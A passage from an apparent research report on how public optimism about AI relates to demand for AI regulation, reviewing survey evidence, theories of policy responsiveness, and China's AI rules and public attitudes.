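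Fear of losing control of AI mattered far more to support for stricter rules than hopes for an easier life. Among people who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% wanted stricter rules, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the idea. A campaign that raised hopes about AI's uses without changing this fear would probably have little effect on demand for strict rules.

### Trust in companies and trust in government

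*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined support for much tougher measures in the United States, using the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. One scale measured support for slowing AI development, and the other measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient machines.

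Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. The study measures effects in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's answers spread. People one standard deviation more worried than average were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans, after adjusting for trust and background. People who trusted AI systems more were less supportive of both. The effect of trust on support for a slowdown was −0.37 before adjusting for perceived risk and −0.18 after. About half of that effect may therefore come from trusting people seeing less danger, as the first two links of the chain require, but a survey taken at one time cannot prove this.

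Perceived risk has a correlation above 0.6 with support for restrictions in this survey, compared with 0.11 with general support for regulation in the seven-country study. The surveys asked people to support different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Someone hopeful about AI can easily agree that it requires regulation but has an obvious reason to oppose a ban. Agreement bias may explain some of the rest, because the AIMS questions on risk and bans all asked people to agree or disagree.

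Americans who trusted AI companies were less likely to want a slowdown, while trust in government was associated with more support for both a slowdown and bans. The association with trust in government appears only after adjustment, when comparing people who trust AI and its makers equally. In the raw data, trust in government has almost no correlation with support for either measure (−0.05 and −0.01), because people who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and general support for regulation, though respondents who trusted their government were more likely to prefer that it write the rules rather than firms.

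### Frequent users who still want more regulation

Newer American polls compare people by how much they use AI. In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. These are the results from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

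| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Government has done too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, were three times as likely as non-users to expect a positive impact. They were only 8 points less likely to say the government had done too little, a gap that sampling error alone could produce in groups of this size. The pollster had found a similar gap of 7 points earlier in the year, but with mostly the same respondents. Heavy users were also the least likely to say there was too much regulation. They stand out for being satisfied with the current level, and satisfied people have less reason to lobby or protest. However, heavy use is an imperfect measure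 of optimism, since most heavy users did not expect a positive impact.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported similar attitudes in August 2026. Fifty-nine percent of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Worry was also common among daily users.

### Why liking a technology makes it seem safer

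All of these studies compare people who already differ. Experiments on the affect heuristic come closer to showing that a favourable feeling itself lowers perceived risk. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* explains that relying on an overall feeling is easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when a judgment is complex. If people do this, they should see less risk in things they consider more beneficial, even though many useful things are also dangerous.

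Alhakami and Slovic had studied this inverse relationship in 1994, but a correlation might only mean that people had noticed which technologies were both useful and safe. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) therefore set out to change people's feelings about technologies. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic, 2009) describes how they gave people information designed to make nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives seem more or less favourable. When people learned that a technology had large benefits, they judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about its risks. When they learned that its risks were high, they judged its benefits to be lower. In another experiment, people had to answer under time pressure, which left less time for analysis, and the inverse relationship grew stronger.

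The original experiment found a correlation of −0.74 between judgments of risk and benefit, but the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from −0.92 to −0.30. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) repeated the experiment in two larger studies with stricter analysis and again found a strong negative relationship. Judgments of risk shifted more readily than judgments of benefit, which fits the weakening claim because that claim depends on good news reducing fear. The relationship could also depend on people's mood.

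For AI itself the evidence is weaker, because it consists of correlations. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked people to judge statements about what AI might do. Outcomes rated as more beneficial also tended to be rated as less risky (a correlation of −0.52). But this compares topics, and some uses of AI probably are both more useful and safer than others, so people could produce the same pattern by judging each one sensibly. In the German survey, which allows a comparison between people, 64% of those who strongly doubted that AI would make life easier strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly believed AI would make life easier.

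The Annenberg figures suggest that the effect has limits outside the laboratory. In Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, heavy users were far more likely than non-users to expect AI to help medical research (72% against 31%) and education (44% against 14%). Yet the two groups were about equally likely to expect it to harm privacy (69% and 68%) and jobs (57% and 58%). If a general good feeling about AI shaped all these judgments, heavy users should have been less worried about those harms. People who know a technology well may judge each of its effects separately, in which case optimism about medicine would do little to weaken demand for privacy rules.

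### Elites and the public

Officials and executives may have different preferences from the people they answer to. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

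This could matter for the later links of the chain, because politicians and their advisers mostly come from the first group. But the result is exploratory, and it may partly reflect where the elite respondents live. People with high incomes made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only 13% of the American one. The Chinese sample as a whole shows the same combination of a weak preference for safety and a strong preference for government. The study's elites are also well-off members of the public, not lawmakers.

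AI experts, another elite group, also give AI's risks less weight than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that perceived risks counted for significantly less in experts' overall judgments of AI, while perceived benefits counted about equally for both groups. One explanation it offers is that familiarity makes the risks seem smaller. A government that mainly consults experts and business leaders could therefore hear less concern about safety than its voters feel.

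### What people mean by regulation, and what they would pay for it

Answers about regulation depend heavily on what the rules are meant to protect. In the Ipsos poll for Google, which asked about rules to protect industries from AI, 37% of Germans and 46% of Britons put regulation before innovation. In the survey that asked people to choose between innovation and people's safety, about 68% and 69% chose safety. Indians' answers hardly differed between the two surveys (54% and 53%). The samples and dates differ, but Indians appear the most supportive of regulation in the first survey and among the least concerned in the second, mostly because the Europeans' answers differed between the two.

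Public support for AI also depends on how it is used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications, found that people tend to support AI that adds to human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that replaces judgment or threatens rights, as in surveillance. It also found that researchers often use words such as "attitude", "trust" and "acceptance" interchangeably, although someone can accept a system without trusting it. In the seven-country experiment, the preference for safety was about equally strong for work, policing and war, so that result at least does not depend on one alarming use.

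Respondents chose between safety and innovation without giving anything up or being told what they would lose by choosing safety. If safety rules delayed a new medicine or made a favourite service more expensive, hopeful people might drop their support faster than worried people, because they expect more from the technology. An experiment could test this by randomly adding a price or a delay to each proposal. It could also ask whether respondents would vote against a candidate who disagreed with their choice, which would be a closer measure of political pressure.

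## When governments follow public opinion on technology

Hopeful people seem to want somewhat weaker AI rules than worried people do, at least in Germany and the United States. That difference can affect safety only if governments respond to what people want. Political scientists use the term "policy responsiveness" for the way policy changes in response to changes in public opinion. Most of their research on it concerns subjects other than technology, and they disagree about how much influence ordinary people have.

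### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and stops once the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that public opinion works in much the same way. Few people have an exact level of defence spending in mind, but many can say whether they want more or less than they have now. This relative preference, R, is the gap between the level of policy that people prefer, P*, and the actual level, P:

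R = P* − P

Suppose we could score the strictness of a country's AI rules from 0 to 10. The public prefers a 7 and the rules are at 4, so R is 3. Parliament then passes a law that lifts the rules to 6, and R falls to 1. Demand for more regulation has dropped by two-thirds, though nobody has grown more hopeful about AI or changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. A wave of optimism could have the same result without any new law:

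| | Preferred strictness (P*) | Actual strictness (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| After a new law | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| After a wave of optimism and no new law | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A poll only on whether the government should do more would get the same answers in the last two cases. Low demand may therefore mean that strict rules already exist, so comparing demand between countries with different laws is risky. Comparisons within one country are safer because everyone lives under the same rules, so P cancels out. In the German telephone survey, for example, people with high hopes for AI in everyday life were less likely to find the EU's planned rules too lax. That gap reflects different preferences, unless hopeful people also think the rules are stricter than they are.

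Wlezien tested the model on American budgets. Surveys from 1973 to 1991 asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defence, welfare, health, education, the environment and big cities. Net support for more spending is the "too little" share minus the "too much" share. No survey measured the preferred level of spending directly, so for defence Wlezien used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. The public behaved like a thermostat, in that net support for further increases fell when Congress appropriated more money and rose when it appropriated less.

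*Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2010) examined nineteen areas of spending in the United States, Britain and Canada and found that governments adjusted policy when public preferences changed. The response was uneven, and depended partly on how much the public cared about the area and on how the country divided power between branches and levels of government.

Budgets suit this model because governments publish them every year and journalists report them. AI rules are harder for the public to keep track of, and people can't be satisfied by a law they have never heard of. So existing rules probably explain weak demand only in countries where people know about the rules and believe they work. The model implies that if people react to the announcement of a law, a government could relieve pressure by announcing a strict one and barely enforcing it. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* also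 limits the model to partisan issues, where people expect different policies from different parties.

By Wlezien's measure of net support, heavy AI users in Annenberg's American survey wanted more regulation about as much as people who did not use AI, despite their higher hopes for the technology. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI exceeded the share who said it had done too much by 57 points among heavy users and 58 points among non-users.

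Researchers cannot yet repeat the budget test for AI because it requires answers to the same survey question over many years. Dreksler and colleagues know of no comprehensive, long-running survey of attitudes to AI in the United States. They cite one short series, in which support for regulating AI rose between 2020 and 2022 from 57% to 66% among Americans and from 66% to 80% in Britain. Neither country passed a general law regulating AI in those years, so in the terms of the model, the public's preferred level of regulation must have risen, and it did so before ChatGPT was released.

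### How much influence ordinary people have

Reviews of the research have become less confident that public opinion affects policy. In a 2003 review of studies in major journals, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The effect stayed strong after the studies accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. In *The Determinants of Public Policy*, Burstein (2020) found that the factors researchers expect to influence policy, including public opinion, more often than not have no effect, and that researchers seldom report the size of the effects they do find. However, the factors that gave policymakers the most information about what the public wanted had more influence than the others.

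Even these results may slightly overstate how closely governments follow public opinion. Pollsters tend to ask about issues that are already in the news, where politicians have the most reason to listen. They rarely ask how soon a company should have to report a failure of its AI system, and governments can't follow public opinion on such a question if people haven't formed one or nobody has measured it.

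The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known sceptical study in 2014. They gathered 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to American federal policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people with median incomes and people at the 90th percentile, about $146,000 per household in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

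Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens predicted policy well when considered alone. But when their statistical model also included affluent people and interest groups, the estimated effect of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the effect was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two influences held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% when support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five.

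Bashir (2015) doubts that the data can support such a stark conclusion. Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things (their preferences correlate at 0.78 even after a correction for survey error), so the model has little information for separating the two groups' influence. Bashir tested a similar regression on artificial data in which average citizens had a known amount of influence. When their true effect was 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the regression still estimated it at roughly zero in over 20% of trials. Bashir also found that on questions where the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did.

 

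Bashir fairly objects that Gilens and Page claim more than their data can show. The influence of average citizens could be close to zero or more than half that of the affluent.

Neither side disputes that the American system favours leaving things as they are. In Gilens and Page's data, a policy change with narrow majority support was adopted about 30% of the time, and one with 80% support only about 43% of the time. New safety measures are changes, so this bias works against them whatever the public mood.

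The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much optimism could matter. If the narrow majorities averaged 55% support and the large ones 85%, proposals with 30 points more support succeeded 13 percentage points more often. The German survey suggested that even a large rise in hopes for AI would lower demand for stricter rules by less than 3 points. At the American rate, that would cut the chance of a new rule by about one point (3 × 13/30). This estimate combines data from two countries and treats a correlation as a cause, but the effect would be large only if the estimate were far too low.

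Optimism among the affluent may matter more than optimism among the general public. Elite respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment cared less than others about putting safety before innovation. If governments listen mainly to people like them, a country where most people are worried about AI could still get weak rules because its well-off citizens are optimistic, and average national opinion would not show this.

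Small organised groups can also have a disproportionate influence on policy. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes a book that compiled 790 significant changes in American domestic policy since 1945. Policy historians credited these changes to interest groups more often than to public opinion, events or the media. The groups were often advocacy groups that claim to speak for the public, although business lobbies are far more numerous. A few thousand very worried people who organise might therefore influence policy more than millions who are mildly uneasy.

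### When voters are watching

Governments respond more to public opinion on issues that voters notice. *Democratic deficit on salient issues immigration and healthcare in the states* (2018) studied seven prominent policy issues in the American states and found that states were more likely to match policy to public opinion when the majority was large. Politicians also misjudge what their voters want, though some research finds they do so less on issues voters care about.

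Culpepper's theory of quiet politics explains what happens on issues that get little public attention. His 2011 book compared rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared who was allowed to buy a company, and legislators depended on managers for expertise. Business organisations helped write the rules in informal working groups and largely got what they wanted. But executive pay made people angry, so politicians could win votes by opposing business on it.

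Much of AI regulation resembles takeover law more than executive pay because it depends on technical details, such as which tests a system must pass and what counts as a serious incident. The companies that build the systems know most about these details. Even a highly publicized law leaves them to officials, who settle them after most voters have stopped following the issue.

Attention alone doesn't favour strict rules, though. A study of climate policy in six wealthy countries from 1995 to 2010 found that governments responded to what people wanted rather than to the issue's prominence alone. Prominence mattered most when people also wanted action.

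Optimism about AI could weaken political pressure more by making people inattentive than by changing what they want. Suppose 60% of voters want stricter AI rules and one in twenty of those, or 3% of all voters, would change their vote over the issue. If optimism lowers support for stricter rules to 57%, that 3% falls only to 2.85%. But if optimism also makes people lose interest, so that only one in forty supporters would change their vote, it falls to about 1.4%. The AI surveys described so far measure what people want much better than how much attention they pay.

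### Focusing events

The salience of an issue can change overnight. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. That timing deprives companies and officials of their usual chance to keep a problem quiet. Groups that have long wanted stricter rules gain an audience and a vivid example.

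The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard case. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker ran aground in Alaska. People already knew that oil was harmful, and draft laws already existed, but the spill made further delay embarrassing.

Many disasters change nothing, however. Birkland found that the response depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event and whether people agree about what it means. Public optimism could therefore matter after a disaster even if it has little effect in ordinary times. A hopeful public may be more likely than a worried one to treat an accident as one company's mistake rather than as proof that the technology is unsafe. But an accident might also shock hopeful people more because they did not expect it.

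### How regulators treat different risks

Research on risk regulation also finds a limited role for public opinion. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin compared how Britain handled nine risks, including dangerous dogs, radon, pesticides, benzene, local road accidents and released sex offenders. They tested three possible explanations for the differences: the failure of markets and lawsuits to control the risk, public opinion, and pressure from organised interests. Each explained only part of the pattern, but pressure from organised interests generally explained more than public opinion did.

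Britain's responses to dangerous dogs and radon both fit the idea that regulators follow public feeling. After newspapers reported a series of savage attacks, Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which banned certain types of dog. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes far more deaths than dog attacks, through lung cancer, but it alarmed few people, and the government relied mostly on advice to householders. Pesticide regulation fits the idea less well, because farmers and manufacturers had a large stake in the details of the rules.

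This comparison suggests that public opinion is most likely to shape AI rules when the harms are easy to picture and no powerful industry is defending the practices that cause them. Rules on testing the most advanced systems meet neither condition.

### What governments did with comments on AI

Public consultations let researchers directly observe officials receiving opinions about AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared an American consultation on AI models whose inner settings anyone can download, a Colombian one on a national plan for ethical AI, and an Australian one on responsible AI in general.

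| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comments | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 |
| Comments received | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group of commenters | Individuals (74%) | Academia (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published comments) |

The consultations drew about one comment per million people in the United States and Colombia and about twenty per million in Australia. The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 further ones, which few people would choose to answer. Colombia published its draft two days before the consultation opened and the final plan six days after it closed. The final plan kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the published plan did not show which.

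Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and a town hall, published a reply that matched concerns to planned measures, and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. Australia's consultation overlapped with the final report of an official inquiry into Robodebt, a government scheme that used an algorithm to claim welfare debts unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have acted like a focusing event, making people more willing to take part.

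People who answer official notices are rarely typical of the public, so officials who ignore these comments are not necessarily ignoring public opinion. In the American consultation, anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI. If officials had done what those commenters asked, there might have been fewer restrictions than most Americans say they want.

Low participation is also poor evidence that people are content. Aaronson and Moreno report that only 32% of people across OECD countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. People who worry about AI have little reason to comment if they expect officials to ignore them.

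## China: a hopeful public and many rules

China is the hardest case for the claim that optimism weakens pressure for safety measures. Its public ranks among the most hopeful about AI in world surveys, yet its regulators have issued a series of binding AI rules since 2022. The claim could still hold if many of these rules have little to do with safety, or if the officials who wrote them were not responding to the public.

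### What the rules require

Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes three general laws as the pillars of the system. They cover cybersecurity (2017), data security (2021) and personal information (2021). Regulators have since added separate rules for particular uses of AI as those uses have spread.

| Rule | Date | Main requirements | Main concern |
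|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force 2022 | Explain the algorithm to users, let them opt out of targeting, and do not use their data to charge them different prices | Unfair treatment, unwanted content |
| Synthetic media | In force January 2023 | Mark deepfakes and check users' identities | Deception, unwanted content |
| Generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Keep output in line with "socialist core values", moderate content, assess security before launch | Content the state forbids |
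| Labelling | In force September 2025 | Put visible and hidden labels on AI-made content | Deception, untraceable content |
| Ethics review | Issued April 2026 | Have an ethics committee review projects before they start, with a second expert review for some high-risk projects | Harmful research |
| AI companions | In force July 2026 | Intervene when users are in danger, and offer no virtual partners to minors | Dependence, self-harm, harm to children |

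The labelling rule can protect both the public and the state. Its visible labels are watermarks, text notices or audio prompts, and its hidden labels are digital identifiers in a file's metadata, according to China Economic Review's *China enforces AI content labelling rules*. A visible label can warn someone that a video of a relative asking for money is fake. A hidden label helps the authorities find out who made the video, whether that person is a fraudster or a satirist. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an article in which an official describes such tracing as a purpose of the system.

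The rule on AI companions comes closest to an ordinary safety measure. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and must pass a security assessment once they have a million registered users, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. The rule became weaker in some respects between draft and final text, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Protection for children became stricter, with parental consent for users under 14 and the ban on virtual partners.

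The main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Communist Party body that oversees content rules, security assessments, labelling and the register where companies file their algorithms. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC punished several apps that year, including the video editor Jianying and the video generator Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules. Politically sensitive output is a more immediate danger to most Chinese developers' businesses than any future dangerous capability, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an analysis from an American think tank.

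Courts are a second route. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false statements by AI. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes them as guidance under existing laws. Providers of software such as chatbots are liable for harm only if they are at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) adds that providers of more autonomous systems owe users more care, and that the standard is harsher for robots.

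### Few binding rules against severe accidents

None of the rules in the table specifically requires a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control. The ethics reviews might catch such dangers, but that depends largely on standards that Chinese institutes have not yet written. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI without creating new duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, another edition of Concordia AI's newsletter.

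China does address severe risks in official guidance. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024 under the CAC's supervision. The first edition warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The second added that such a system could emerge from a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. It also recognised that people could misuse openly available models, but proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

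The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), notes that AI has begun to improve itself and calls for vigilance about whether its development will escape human control. A separate appendix covers agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. But the framework names promoting AI innovation as the first priority. It is also non-binding guidance. In a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct. Because regulators have wide discretion, companies may treat the framework as more than advice, but there is no known penalty for failing to follow it.

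Practice also lags behind the guidance. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. *AI Safety in China #21* notes that China's first national standards on AI security also dealt with current harms. Official bodies have been more active on agents. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, and in May regulators issued guidelines under which users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

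Chinese AI companies published little about safety until recently. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models and that MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model. These steps are voluntary. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and to Chinese officials, who have announced plans for legislation covering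 AI's whole life cycle.

China is a weaker counterexample than the number of its rules suggests. It regulates what AI may show people more strictly than most countries do, and it has real protections against fraud and for children. But for severe accidents and loss of control, which would matter most if AI became very powerful, it has mainly guidance and promises. This is roughly what we would expect in a hopeful country if optimism weakens pressure for safety measures, though countries with worried publics may have nothing stronger.

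### Hopeful students who want regulation

Evidence on what Chinese people want from AI policy is scarce. In *Survey*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through online forums open only to each university's students and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 85.3% agreed that the government should regulate it.

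Corvino and Li see this combination as distinctive. They write that in other countries, optimism about AI typically goes with calls for less regulation, but they cite no evidence. The Pew and Ipsos polls and the German telephone survey give the claim some support, but the tendency is weak, and India, where the public is hopeful, is an exception.

The contrast with China is also smaller than it looks. Corvino and Li cite an American poll from November 2022 in which 82% supported government regulation of AI, only slightly below the share of Chinese students. Support was lower in other American polls, at 55% and 70%, but those respondents were considering a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates medicines. The students only had to agree that the government should regulate AI in some way.

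The published totals also don't show whether hopeful students were less likely than their classmates to want regulation. If 80% were hopeful and 85.3% wanted regulation, then at least 65.3% (80 + 85.3 − 100) and at most 80% were both. At the minimum, about 82% of the hopeful students and all of the others wanted regulation. At the maximum, all of the hopeful students and about 27% of the others did. The totals therefore neither support nor refute the idea that optimism lowers demand for regulation.

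The two countries differ more clearly on whether to pause AI development. Among the students, 35% favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 43% opposed it, whereas between 51% and 61% of respondents in American polls from 2023 supported a pause. In a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, about 91% of respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services, but only 27% would pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a further 6% would pause all research on large models. Hopeful people in China seem willing to have AI regulated as long as development can continue.

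The students did see dangers. They most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the most concerning risk, which is notable in a country whose government runs extensive camera surveillance. Although 64% rejected the idea that AI could threaten human existence, only 49% worried little or not at all about its effects on their own lives, compared with 72% in an American survey with the same wording. A public that expects AI to benefit society can still worry more about its personal effects than a more pessimistic public does.

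These answers may not reflect what the Chinese public thinks. Elite students are a poor guide to the whole population, and the question about regulation asked them, in effect, whether they supported a government policy. Anyone afraid of giving the wrong answer would have known to express support. The survey was anonymous, but participants gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which could have identified them.

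### Enthusiasm or fear of missing the last bus

Some of the optimism in polls may also reflect fear. Zilan Qian argued in the magazine Asterisk in May 2026 that the usual survey questions cannot distinguish people who are excited about AI from people who feel they have no choice but to embrace it. Someone may agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because falling behind seems disastrous, which is why Chinese parents once agreed that English was beneficial. In one survey Qian cites, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs.

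Qian traces this attitude to the reform of state-owned industry in the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Many also lost the housing, medical care, schools and circle of friends that came with a state job. During the same decade, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold. With some people getting rich while others lost everything, it was easy to conclude that those who failed had been too slow or too lazy. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a resulting "last bus" mentality, the belief that each new opportunity is the last and that nobody will help those who miss it.

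On Qian's account, the last bus was English lessons around 2000 and coding in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people bought basic AI courses. In 2026 people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite repeated official warnings about its security. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that one of these warnings, the Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. People who knew about the danger and installed the agent anyway fit Qian's account better than the theory that liking a technology makes it seem safe.

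If Qian is right, some people who give hopeful answers in Chinese polls also see risks, so their answers don't show that they want little protection. But the same mentality could still reduce political pressure. Qian notes that Americans who want to regulate or pause AI believe that the change can still be steered, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such option. People who see a technology as unstoppable will focus on adapting to it, and may make no political demands even if it frightens them.

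However, the argument rests on history and examples rather than measurement, and Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, especially among those who gained from the reforms. Ipsos found that fewer than half of Chinese respondents were nervous about AI products, which suggests that open anxiety is not the norm, although people can fear being left behind without fearing the products. A survey could distinguish enthusiasm from this fear by asking whether people would prefer AI to develop more slowly if everyone else had to slow down too. Many of those who fear being left behind would say yes, while people who truly welcome AI would say no.

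### State media and the missing pessimists

The Chinese state encourages people to interpret events hopefully. Its media present technological change as inevitable and urge people to seize new opportunities, and censors have removed or omitted much of the record of the layoffs. Propaganda cannot create enthusiasm at will, however. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that celebrated Windows 98, as "New Bot", a song about AI and robots. The remake did not become a hit, and listeners left comments under the original mourning the optimism of that time.

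China's shortage of prominent AI pessimists is easier to explain. SCSP reports that when American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". National policy aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and other new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A Chinese scientist who campaigned for a pause would oppose that policy and appear to side with a foreign rival. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies.

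Some Chinese specialists are concerned about AI's dangers. Academics have signed international statements on extinction risk, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has defined "red lines" and "yellow lines" for dangerous capabilities. SCSP judges that this community has far less authority than the ministries responsible for security and industry. It also notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a discussion of dangerous AI can easily become one about protecting the state. When the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk in September 2026, he put political security first, including the danger that a fake video of a senior leader might set off unrest.

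We can therefore infer little about the number of pessimists from their silence. Kuran and Sunstein found that people who doubt a danger censor themselves during a panic about it. In China, people who worry about AI may be the ones censoring themselves, which would make public confidence look more unanimous than it is.

### Where pressure comes from without elections

Chinese citizens cannot vote their national government out, but officials still have reasons to listen to them. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested which of these reasons matter. They used official websites to ask 2,103 county governments for help obtaining welfare payments, varying the wording at random. About a third of counties replied to the plain request. When the writer hinted at organising a protest, or at complaining to higher authorities,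 the reply rate rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no clear difference.

Officials in this experiment responded to the threat of trouble from the public or from their superiors. Letter writers gained little by expressing support. This resembles political pressure in a democracy. Yet more than half of the counties ignored even the threatening letters, and asking a county office for welfare is very different from seeking a national rule on AI testing.

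Censorship limits how far such pressure can grow. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them. In a 2013 paper, they found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Complaints about an AI product can therefore reach officials and even help them, but a campaign for a national pause would look like the organising that censors suppress.

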